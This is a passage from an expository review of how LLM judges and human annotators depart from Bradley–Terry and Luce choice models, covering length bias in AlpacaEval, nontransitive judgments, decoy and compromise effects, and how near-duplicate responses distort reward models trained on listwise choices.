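The model fails if the bonus depends on the difference between the two lengths and levels off as that difference grows. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, has a length correction of this kind. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced it because developers could raise their scores by making their models more verbose. They fitted a regression in which the log-odds of model m over baseline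 b on instruction x are

(θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh((L_m − L_b)/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x.

Here θ is a model's general strength, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ describes how a model's performance varies with difficulty. The middle term is the length effect, where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ sets the size of the effect. Tanh is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1, so extra length can never add more than φ. Dubois and colleagues chose tanh because they expected strong diminishing returns from length differences.

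Suppose φ = 1 and three equally good responses differ in length by steps of s. The table compares this curve with a fixed bonus that gives the same results for neighbouring lengths.

| Comparison | Length difference | Fixed bonus: log-odds (share) | tanh bonus: log-odds (share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long over medium | s | 0.76 (68%) | 0.76 (68%) |
| Medium over short | s | 0.76 (68%) | 0.76 (68%) |
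| Long over short | 2s | 1.52 (82%) | 0.96 (72%) |

The curve breaks the chain rule, because tanh(1) + tanh(1) = 1.52 but tanh(2) = 0.96, so no three separate scores reproduce the last column. Any other curve has the same problem, since the only continuous functions that satisfy f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y are straight lines through zero.

This violation can't be detected in AlpacaEval's own data because the benchmark uses a star design, comparing every model with the same baseline. The baseline's length is fixed for a given instruction, so the tanh term depends only on the other response's length and can be part of that response's score. The tanh curve conflicts with the Bradley–Terry model only when two non-baseline responses are compared. Its use in the regression is therefore no evidence that the judge's preference levels off as the length difference grows.

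Dubois and colleagues compute the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over instructions. Without the length term, the probabilities on each instruction follow a Bradley–Terry model in which model m has the score θ_m + ψ_mγ_x.

The length correction made the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its uncorrected win rate against its standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The correction narrowed this range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this improvement was modest (p = 0.07).

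The regression can still attribute differences in quality to length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that a reliable estimate needs both long and short responses from each model, which AlpacaEval does not check. Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit the correction by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The regression then attributed the losses to length, and the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%.

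### How much do people and judges prefer length?

In PRIMEAPE, a recent comparison of people and LLM judges on the same pairs, Mikhailov and colleagues found that people favoured the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons and judges in 64.9%, with ties adjusted for. Ten of the twelve judges favoured length more than people did. GPT-4o-mini differed most, by 11.3 percentage points, while Gemini-2.5-Pro exceeded people by 2.8. On overall quality, judges and people barely differed when the two lengths were within 25% of each other, but judges favoured the longer response by 9.1 points more than people did when it was at least twice as long.

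This increase fits both a fixed bonus and one that levels off, since both grow with the difference. Longer responses may also contain more useful material. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work that splits a response's win rate into a part independent of length and a part that reflects how much information it contains. That work attributes most of longer responses' advantage to the added information.

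In *Judging the Judges* (not the paper by Shi and colleagues with the same main title), Soumik (2026) tried to separate length from content. He gave five judges 50 pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have declared these pairs ties. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer version minus the share on which it chose the shorter. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

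The positive scores are good evidence that some judges reward padding, but the evidence that Claude prefers conciseness is weak, because −0.12 amounts to a margin of only six pairs. Soumik states at one point that every model had a negative bias, which his own figures contradict. All the judges did well when the answers really differed in completeness, choosing the complete version 88% to 100% of the time on 25 pairs in which he had cut one answer short. The experiment cannot show whether the bonus levels off as answers get longer, because the expanded pairs all had roughly the same length ratio.

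Reward models can also prefer short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. The DeBERTa model chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, scored 81.2% with concise correct solutions and 56.2% with verbose ones. A pointwise reward model's length preference is always a difference between two scores, so it cannot show whether the judges who labelled the training data had a preference of that form.

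In an older experiment, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) varied length more finely. They generated 100 answers to each of three creative writing prompts and plotted GPT-4's verdicts against the percentage difference in word count. GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer when the difference was large enough, and the shape of the curve varied between prompts. Saito and colleagues also found that the people who labelled HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between chatbot conversations, preferred longer answers.

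Even a fixed bonus produces a curve that flattens at the top in plots like these, because a share cannot exceed 100%. We would have to plot log-odds to see whether the bonus itself levels off. The near-certain choices are evidence against a low ceiling, since a bonus with φ = 1 could never give the longer of two equally good answers more than 73% of the choices. But the longer answers may also have been better. An effect that depends on the ratio of two lengths can fit the model perfectly, as the bonus for each doubling does.

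A cleaner experiment would write one answer at three lengths with the same content, compare all three pairs in both orders and check whether the log-odds are additive. In the earlier table, the two forms differ by 0.56 in log-odds for the longest comparison. With 500 independent judgments per pair, this difference would be about three standard errors, so the test would not need an especially large number of judgments. PRIMEAPE already pairs five responses to each instruction in every combination, so it includes all three comparisons among any three responses. However, its responses differ in content as well as length, and each pair has only one human judgment.

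### Judging options together and alone

The length curve is one way an opponent can change the value of a response's features. Psychologists have found that comparison itself has a more basic effect. People can prefer one of two options when they see both together and the other when they see each alone.

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Hsee argued that this happened because a torn cover is easy to judge alone, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000.

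This reversal does not by itself violate the Bradley–Terry model, because the model describes choices between options that people see together, and all of those choices could follow a single set of rewards. A problem arises when developers use these rewards to measure how good a response is on its own, because annotators usually compare two responses, while the eventual user may see only one. If a feature such as coverage is hard to judge without a comparison, the reward model may give it more weight than users would.

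Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, explain related reversals without assuming that the options' values change. They studied lotteries and delayed payments, where people often choose one option but put a higher price on the other. In their theory, people compare options imprecisely, and comparisons are harder when each option has advantages that the other lacks. When an option is hard to compare with prices, people's valuations move towards the middle of the price list. Consistent with this, the reversals disappeared in the aggregate when people stated a matching probability or delay instead of a price.

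Their theory also predicts a violation of the Bradley–Terry model in ordinary pairs, because the probability of a choice depends on the difference in value divided by the distance between the options' features. Suppose, for illustration, that the log-odds equal this ratio, and that responses a, b and c have values of 2, 1.5 and 1. If the distance is 0.5 between a and b, 0.5 between b and c, and 1 between a and c, the ratio is 1 for every pair. The better response then wins 73% of the time in each pair, but the chain rule requires a to beat c 88% of the time.

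These choices are noisy but unbiased, because the better option in a pair still wins more often. Shubatt and Yang's experiments support the link between trade-offs and noise. Participants were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer when a problem was repeated if the trade-offs were hardest than if they were easiest. The options were simple combinations of numbers, such as payments and dates, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to long texts.

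### When the largest differences get the most attention

In another family of models, which features count depends on the two items being compared. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, start from a Bradley–Terry model in which each item's reward is a weighted sum of its features. They then assume that people compare two items only on the few features that differ most between them. The weights stay fixed, but a feature that counts when an item is compared with one alternative may be ignored when it is compared with another.

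Suppose a judge compares responses only on the feature on which they differ most. The table shows how much accuracy and length each contribute to the reward of three responses.

| Response | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0.8 |
| c | 1 | 0 |

The log-odds of a over b are 1, because accuracy differs more than length and so only accuracy counts. The log-odds of b over c are 0.8, because only length differs. The chain rule therefore requires log-odds of 1.8 for a over c, which means a should win 86% of the time. But accuracy gives log-odds of only 1, so a wins 73% of the time. No single reward for b fits both of its comparisons, because its extra length helps against c but has no effect against a.

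Bower and Balzano's main evidence comes from people who judged which of two US electoral districts had the more compact shape. District A beat B in 100% of comparisons, and B beat C in 67%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A should do at least as well against C as against B, but A beat C only 70% of the time. Bower and Balzano suggest that A differs from the other two in an obvious way, which dominates people's judgment whenever A is in the pair, while B and C are so similar that people have to consider every feature.

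Differences between people could explain the same percentages. If 67% of people rank the districts A, B, C, 30% rank them C, A, B, and 3% rank them A, C, B, these rankings reproduce all three percentages exactly without anyone changing how they weigh the features. However, the researchers who collected the data found evidence that most people agree on a common ranking of districts.

The wider dataset contained 48 sets of three districts in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third. The Bradley–Terry model requires the first to beat the third by at least the larger of the other two margins. This condition failed in 17 sets, although the first district still beat the third in all 48. Chance could account for some of these failures, because the 94 pairs averaged only about 55 comparisons each (5,150 in total).

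Bower and Balzano then used the pairwise choices to predict how people would rank longer lists of districts. Their salience model had a higher rank correlation than the weighted-sum version of Bradley–Terry on six of seven test sets (0.48 against 0.20 on one of them). But a neural network that gave each district one fixed score also beat the weighted sum on most of the sets, and it beat the salience model on one. Some of the salience model's advantage over the weighted sum may therefore come from the limits of adding up features rather than from an effect of the opponent. On a second dataset, in which people compared pictures of shoes, the salience model predicted choices no better than the weighted sum.

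### One response against several opponents

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on LLM judges in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions, keeping each answer the same while changing its opponent. They obtained preference probabilities from the judge's output and averaged them over both display orders. For selected sets of three models, they used the log-odds from two of the comparisons on an instruction to predict the third, then measured how far the observed probability was from the prediction.

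The predictions failed to some degree for every set of models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three answers also contradicted each other, for example by forming a cycle, on 4% to 8.5% of instructions. This rate was highest when all three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences contradicted each other on 21% to 23% of instructions.

Averaging over display orders could explain some of the failed predictions, since averaged probabilities generally do not fit a Bradley–Terry model. But it cannot explain cycles if the order effect b is constant, because the average is then above one half exactly when the reward gap is positive, so the favourites form a consistent ranking. The cycles must come from random variation, an order effect that differs between pairs, or a real effect of the opponent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that position bias contributed to the inconsistencies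 but was not their only cause.

Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions removed the cycles, but the ranking of models still depended on which model served as the baseline. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Bradley–Terry can therefore give a useful ranking even when it fails on individual triples, because each score averages over many opponents.

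The experiment does not show which features of the opponents mattered, since their answers differed in length, content and style. To isolate length, an experimenter could pad one response without adding content and check whether its log-odds of winning shift equally against short, medium and long opponents. There appears to be no such published test for LLM judges or for people comparing chatbot answers, although one may exist within a study of another subject.

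## Does a third response change the choice between two?

Some judges see more than two responses at a time. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) prompts an LLM judge to rank seven responses from best to worst. If the independence of irrelevant alternatives held, the odds between any two responses would be the same with or without the other five. Experiments on people and language models show that an added option can change the odds between two others, sometimes even when almost nobody chooses it. Nearly all of these experiments used short labels or lists of attributes, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to full answers.

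### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Suppose annotators care about accuracy and clarity, and split evenly between two responses. X scores 80 for accuracy and 40 for clarity, while Y scores 40 and 80. The table uses invented shares to illustrate what might happen if we add a third response.

| Added response | Accuracy | Clarity | Share of X | Share of Y | Share of added response | Odds of X over Y |
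|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% | 50% | – | 1.0 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 1.4 |
| E | 100 | 20 | 45% | 30% | 25% | 1.5 |
| S | 78 | 42 | 26% | 49% | 25% | 0.5 |

Response D produces the attraction effect. It is worse than X on both attributes but more accurate than Y. Hardly anyone chooses D, yet its presence moves choices from Y to X. Researchers call D the decoy, X the target and Y the competitor.

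Response E produces the compromise effect. E is more accurate than X but less clear, so X falls between E and Y on both attributes and is chosen more often relative to Y.

Response S produces the similarity effect. S is nearly identical to X and about as good, so most of the choices S receives would otherwise have gone to X, and Y's share rises relative to X's.

D and S are both close to X but have opposite effects. The direction of the effect depends on whether the added response is clearly worse than X or a real alternative to it.

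### Regularity

All three effects break the rule of constant odds. Regularity is a weaker condition, which requires only that adding an option never raises the share of another. In symbols, if x belongs to a set S and S is part of a larger set T, then

P(x chosen from S) ≥ P(x chosen from T).

Luce's model always satisfies regularity, because a new option adds its strength to the denominator of every other option's share without changing the numerator. In the table, only D violates regularity, by raising X's share from 50% to 57%. E and S change the odds but lower the shares of both original responses. A compromise effect can also violate regularity if it raises the middle option's share above its original value.

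Regularity is useful because it also holds for mixtures of people with different tastes. Anyone whose favourite among X, Y and D is X also prefers X when only X and Y are on offer, so the people who choose X from the three are a subset of those who choose it from the two. The same argument covers one person whose tastes vary at random, provided the variation doesn't depend on the options shown.

A similarity effect can therefore come from mixing annotators with fixed tastes, as with the dog lovers and cat lovers who choose between "dog", "cat" and "feline". Such a mixture cannot violate regularity, so a violation shows that the set of options changed how at least some people chose. Fixed tastes could produce the compromise effect in the row for E, but only if most of E's supporters would otherwise have chosen Y, which resembles E less than X does.

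### Experiments with people

The economist Gérard Debreu described the similarity problem in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. He imagined a person choosing between a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. The person picks the Debussy three times out of five against either Beethoven recording and is indifferent between the two conductors. Luce's axiom then gives strengths in the ratio 3 to 2 to 2, so the Debussy wins only 3/7 of the time, or 43%, when all three are offered. Under the axiom, adding a second recording of the same symphony is enough to make Beethoven the more likely choice.

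Amos Tversky tested the idea in *Elimination by Aspects* (1972). Eight participants chose repeatedly between dot patterns, between gambles, and between college applicants described by their intelligence and motivation. Each set of three options included two similar ones. Luce's rule held reasonably well for the dots, but for the gambles and applicants the similar options took choices mainly from each other. In Tversky's explanation, a person picks one desirable feature, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option remains. Two similar options are kept or dropped together at most steps, so they split the choices that one of them would get alone.

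Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found the opposite pattern in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). Their 153 student participants chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each described by two attributes. Adding an option that was worse than the target on these attributes, but not worse than the competitor, tended to raise the target's share. This violated regularity, an assumption of most earlier models of choice, including Tversky's.

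Itamar Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) added the compromise effect, in which products gained share when a new option put them in the middle of the set. Simonson also found that the attraction effect tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their choice to others. He suggested that being better than another option on everything is an easy reason to give for choosing a product.

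Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992) gives two of the best-known examples. When people chose between six dollars and an elegant pen, 36% took the pen. When another group could also choose a less attractive pen, only 2% took it, but the elegant pen's share rose to 46%. Its odds against the money went up by more than half. In the other example, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one. After the experimenters added a third, even more expensive camera, the middle one took 57%, the cheapest 22% and the most expensive 21%.

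Each group had only a little over a hundred people, so these examples are better evidence against constant odds than against regularity. The rise from 36% to 46% is about one and a half standard errors, and the rise from 50% to 57% is about one. The change in the odds between the two cheaper cameras, from 1 to 2.6, is about three standard errors. The case that people violate regularity therefore depends on many experiments together, not on either of these alone.

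### The replication dispute

Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin questioned how general the attraction effect is in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014). They could reproduce it when every attribute was described by numbers, such as a toaster oven rated 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. It usually disappeared when people experienced the product, for instance by tasting a drink, or when even one attribute was presented perceptually, such as in a photograph of a motel room. They argued that people who can see or taste something judge each option on its own, so comparisons between options influence the choice less.

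Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reached a similar conclusion in the same journal issue. They made 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect and found a reliable effect in only 11.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in *Let's Be Honest about the Attraction Effect* (2014). They argued that many of the failed replications did not meet the conditions the effect needs. People must notice that the target beats the decoy, and they must not already strongly prefer either the target or the competitor. A decoy can also fail if it is so unappealing that it puts people off the similar target. They added that the effect was always meant to test an assumption about rational choice, and a few clear violations are enough to do that.

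The two sides disagree more about what the data mean than about the data themselves. The numerical experiments can be enough for a psychologist testing whether regularity is a law of choice. But estimating how often decoys distort judgments of text requires knowing how common the necessary conditions are, and the failed replications suggest that they are not very common outside the laboratory.

### How a decoy could work

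One family of models simply adds the influence of the other options to each option's score. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, write the score of option x in the company of a set C of other options as

U(x, C) = U₀(x) + the average of U₁(x, y) over every y in C.

U₀ is a fixed value like a Bradley–Terry reward, and U₁ measures how much appearing beside y helps x. In the worked example, a beats b by 1.1 to 0.8 when the third item is c, but b beats a by 0.9 to 0.7 when the third item is d. The formula can describe almost any context effect involving pairs of options, but it doesn't explain where U₁ comes from.

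A simpler mechanism is counting ranks. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, study a rule that gives each option points for its rank on every attribute. Among three options, first, second and third place earn points in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. In the earlier example, X and Y tie when they are alone, because each comes first on one attribute and second on the other. Once D joins them, the ranking is X, D, Y on accuracy and Y, X, D on clarity. Y has dropped to third on accuracy, while X's ranks are unchanged. Assuming equal attention to both attributes, X now has 5 points, Y has 4 and D has 3.

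The same rule cannot produce the compromise effect. If we add E instead of D, the rankings are E, X, Y and Y, X, E, and all three responses tie at 4 points. Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that this limit holds in general, so the attraction and compromise effects may need separate explanations.

Shubatt and Yang, whose theory of imprecise comparisons also predicts failures of the chain rule, explain the effect without assuming that anyone miscounts. In one of their examples, phone plan 1 costs $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte, and plan 2 costs $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte. Which is better depends on how much data a person uses, so the comparison is hard. Now add a third plan that costs $10.95 a month and $4.45 per gigabyte. It saves five cents a month but charges a dollar more per gigabyte than plan 1, so plan 1 is almost certainly better. The third plan is still hard to compare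 with plan 2. Someone unsure of the plans' values has therefore learned something good about plan 1 and little about plan 2, and may reasonably lean towards plan 1.

On this account, a decoy works only when the target and competitor are hard to compare, and the decoy is easy to compare with the target but not with the competitor. These conditions agree with those in the reply by Huber and his colleagues, and we can use them to think about options that have no numerical attributes.

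### Early tests on language models

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) adapted the classic design for language models. The models chose among frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each described by a price and a quality rating. The decoy was worse than the target by 25% or 50% on price, by 10 to 20 points on quality, or on both. The bias score is the target's share with the decoy present minus its share without it, so a positive score violates regularity. Itzhak and colleagues computed separate scores for targets that cost more than the competitor and those that cost less.

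| Model | Training | Score, expensive target | Score, cheap target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | Pretrained only | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction tuning | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instruction tuning and RLHF | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| T5 | Pretrained only | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral | Pretrained only | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instruction tuning | +0.24 | −0.03 |
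| GPT-4 | Instruction tuning and RLHF | +0.38 | +0.05 |

GPT-4 often declined to choose when the prompt had no example choice, so its scores come from prompts with one unrelated example. The share of its choices that went to the expensive target rose by 38 percentage points, the largest effect in the experiment.

The decoy results only partly support Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion that instruction tuning and RLHF introduce or amplify human-like biases. A model whose choices don't depend on the options' content would score −0.17 rather than zero, because it would choose the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three. DaVinci, which almost always chose the last option, scored −0.15 and −0.17. So a rise from there towards zero in later versions may only mean that the options' content has started to affect the model's choices. Only clearly positive scores show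 an attraction effect, and the tuned models usually had such scores for either expensive or cheap targets, but not both.

Another explanation for Flan-T5's score of −0.18 is that the model chose the more expensive product nearly every time when there was no decoy, so the target's share could only fall. When the decoy cost even more, the model sometimes chose it, even though it was the worse product.

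### Where a decoy works in a hiring decision

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, studied the effect in more detail. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter and choose a candidate for one of six jobs. In one prompt for a nursing job, the target has three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the competitor has six and three. The decoy has two and five, so it is worse than the target on both but better than the competitor on patient care. The prompt described the two qualifications as equally important.

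The order of the candidates and the letters used to label them strongly affected both models, so Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over all six orders. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities from its output and drew 600 answers from GPT-4 for each set of candidates. The decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4. The exception was mechanical engineer, where the candidates were described by their degree and years of experience in computer-aided design. The effect appeared there too when the decoy had the same degree as the target.

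They then tried the decoy at every combination of the two qualifications. The results formed an orderly map:

| Position of the added candidate | Effect on the target's share |
|---|---|
| Worse than the target only | Usually rises |
| Worse than the competitor only | Usually falls |
| Worse than both | Little change |
| Better than the target but ineligible for the job | Often rises, less consistently |
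| More extreme, with the target in the middle | Rises with GPT-4, less so with GPT-3.5 |
| In the middle between target and competitor | Falls markedly |

The ineligible candidates lacked a work permit, so the models had no reason to choose them. Psychologists call such options phantom decoys. The two rows on extreme and middle candidates are signs of a compromise effect. In these rows, the added candidate might have, for example, one year of the first qualification and eight of the second.

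When both qualifications were measured in years of experience, the decoy had the largest effect if it was worse than the target on both. When one qualification was a degree, the decoy had the largest effect if it had the same degree as the target. Sharing a category probably makes two candidates easier to compare. Changing the pronoun had a similar effect on GPT-3.5, which responded to the decoy only when the decoy and target had the same gender. GPT-4 showed no overall difference between male and female decoys, though the results varied by job.

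Valkanova and Yordanov added a warning to the prompt that fully explained the effect, gave an example and advised how to avoid it. They found no significant change in the average bias of either model. With GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for some jobs, such as house cleaner, and slightly increased it for others. With only six jobs, the test could easily have missed a moderate average benefit.

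These models are now several generations old, and in both studies they chose without first reasoning at length. A model that reasons could recognise that the decoy is irrelevant and ignore it. But reasoning could also produce the effect, since "better than C on both qualifications" is a true statement in the target's favour. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

### A test with labels and paraphrases

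The most recent evidence comes from a different kind of system, a commercial model called Jev that reads a text and gives a probability to each label on a list. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev on banking queries, other requests to a digital assistant, and news articles. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made almost 300,000 calls to the model. For each text, they measured the log-odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong label, first with only those two on the list and then with a third added.

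Every kind of added label moved the log-odds. On the two main datasets, a label from an unrelated subject took at most 0.1% of the probability but still produced a typical shift of 0.20 to 0.23, corrected for random variation between calls. A shift of 0.2 changes the odds by about a fifth. These shifts went in different directions for different texts and largely cancelled out, averaging only +0.05 towards the correct label.

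Labels that resembled the wrong rival had a more consistent effect. They moved the log-odds by 0.10 towards the correct label, as the similarity effect predicts, because they took probability from the rival. An attraction effect would have helped the rival instead, and Rajput and colleagues reject that prediction. Their test only loosely matches the classic decoy test, because they chose labels with similar names, and an added label was not necessarily a worse version of the rival in every respect.

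Labels that resembled the correct answer are arguably closer to decoys, since they are similar to it but wrong. They had almost no effect when listed last (+0.01) but shifted the choice toward the correct label when listed first (+0.10). This shift is in the direction of an attraction effect, although the planned analysis used the result for labels listed last.

Rajput and colleagues also added a paraphrase of the incorrect rival label, which allows a comparison between Luce's rule and Tversky's elimination by aspects. Under Luce's rule, the paraphrase gets a full share of its own, which reduces the share of every other label. Under elimination by aspects, the rival and its paraphrase split the rival's original share, and the correct label's share stays the same.

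| | Correct label | Wrong rival | Paraphrase of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Luce's prediction | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Prediction of elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Observed | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The correct label kept nearly all of its probability, and its odds over the original rival rose from 1.9 to 2.7, so Luce's rule fails badly here. The paraphrase took about a third of the combined share of the two wrong labels instead of half, so the two wordings were not fully equivalent for Jev. Neither original label gained probability on average, so regularity held on average.

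Two smaller models help to explain the result. Kev-4B scores each label separately and then scales the scores to add up to one, and adding a third label moved the log-odds between the other two by only 0.01 to 0.03. A version of Qwen3.5-4B that read the whole list in its prompt had shifts of 0.70 to 1.10, much larger than Jev's. An LLM judge that ranks several answers in one prompt also reads them together. However, the Qwen model had no instruction tuning and classified poorly, so its shifts may overstate those of a capable judge.

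The shift also grew with the length of the list. With unrelated labels as padding, it was 0.26 for four labels, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. Rankings of responses usually involve short lists, where the effect was smallest.

### Do decoys work in prose?

None of these experiments used full answers to a question. In the human experiments, replacing numbers with pictures or real experience often removed the attraction effect. With prose, as with pictures, people have to work out for themselves how good each option is on each attribute, so a reader may not notice that one response is both less accurate and less clear than another.

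The best reason to expect decoy effects in prose is that some responses are near-copies of each other. A language model that answers the same prompt several times can produce two answers with the same structure and examples, one of which contains an error or stops too early. A reader can see at once which of the two is better, even if both are hard to compare with a third answer that takes another approach. Shubatt and Yang's theory predicts decoy effects under these conditions. Judges that score each criterion in a rubric may also recreate the numerical setting, because they turn each response into a row of numbers before they choose.

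*Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Carsten Eickhoff in which crowd workers rated documents for relevance. When workers saw one relevant document and two irrelevant ones, one distinctly worse than the other, they tended to rate the better irrelevant document as more relevant. The workers were reading text, so the effect does not seem to require numerical attributes. But they rated documents instead of choosing a winner, so we can't infer from a rise in one document's rating how its odds against another would change.

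Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in records of 841 search sessions. They counted a result as having a decoy if a similar but much less relevant result appeared near it, and found 2,317 such pairs. Users were more likely to click on results with a decoy than on similar results without one, and rated them as more useful. The association with clicks was stronger on easier search tasks, and people who knew less about the topic gave results with a decoy higher ratings.

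This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody assigned the decoys at random. A result can have a decoy only if it is much more relevant than one of its neighbours, so results with decoys will tend to be good. The regressions held other measured conditions constant, but any remaining difference in quality would look like a decoy effect.

No published experiment appears to have added a decoy to a set of full-length answers and measured an LLM judge's choices. A simple test would use two evenly matched answers, X and Y, and a damaged copy of each, made by inserting an error or deleting a necessary step. The judge would see X and Y with the damaged copy of X, and separately with the damaged copy of Y, in all six orders. Both sets contain three responses, so the length of the list cannot explain a difference between them. If decoys affect choices between prose answers, the odds of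 X over Y will be higher with the damaged X than with the damaged Y. With 450 choices of X or Y from each set, a difference of 0.4 in log-odds would be about three standard errors. Showing X and Y alone as well would test regularity, which requires that neither answer win more often with a damaged copy present than without one.

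## What goes wrong when choices from larger sets train a reward model?

Asking annotators to judge several responses at once saves work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that ranking five responses is faster than labelling the ten pairs they form one by one. Some products also collect such data as they run. Xu and colleagues give the example of support staff who pick one of several replies suggested by a language model, which gives the developer a label for further training. But a reward model trained on these choices can learn to favour the kind of response that most people like less, even if every annotator chooses carefully.

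### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of those left, and continues until none remain. Each pick follows Luce's rule, so for K responses numbered from best to worst,

P(ranking) = the product, over i = 1 to K, of e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_(i+1)) + … + e^(r_K)).

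If three responses a, b and c have strengths in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, the ranking a, b, c has probability 6/10 × 3/4 × 1/1 = 0.45. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes. Training again minimises the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability.

If annotators name only their favourite, developers keep just the first factor:

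loss = −log [e^(r_chosen) / the sum of e^r over all responses shown].

*STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching language models to follow complex instructions, uses this form in direct preference optimization (DPO), with one good response and several bad ones. DPO trains the language model on preference data without fitting a separate reward model. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses this form in DPO, but with full rankings.

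Plackett–Luce models fitted to whole lists learn only differences in reward, as pairwise models do, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* wrongly claims that models fitted to whole lists learn an absolute reward scale.

The model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the example, the three rankings that put a above b have probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.067, which add up to 0.667, the same as the probability that a wins when annotators see only a and b. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) calls this property context independence. Real annotators may violate it, partly because the response they ranked first is usually still on the screen while they rank the others.

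### How near-copies split the vote

Xu and colleagues show how IIA can reverse a reward. In their example, 60% of people prefer type 1 responses, 40% prefer type 2, and nobody cares which response of their preferred type they get.

Every annotator sees two type-1 responses, y1 and y2, and one type-2 response, y3. The 60% who prefer type 1 divide evenly between y1 and y2, so the three shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The fit reproduces these shares exactly when

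e^(r_3) / e^(r_1) = 0.4 / 0.3, or r_3 − r_1 = ln(4/3) = 0.29.

Type 2 receives the higher reward, and a language model trained to maximise that reward will produce the responses that only a minority prefers. If the annotators had seen only y2 and y3, the shares would have been 0.6 and 0.4. The fit would have given r_3 − r_2 = ln(2/3) = −0.41, which puts the two in the right order.

The two answers differ by ln 2 because y1 and y2 split votes that either would have received alone. More generally, when n responses are perfect substitutes, each loses ln n in fitted reward relative to a response with no substitutes.

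Xu and colleagues prove a more general result for sets of responses sampled at random from a language model. The reward model scores type 2 higher than type 1 whenever type 1's average share of the responses, across sets that contain both types, exceeds the share of people who prefer type 1. They assume unlimited data and a reward model that gives all responses of the same type the same score.

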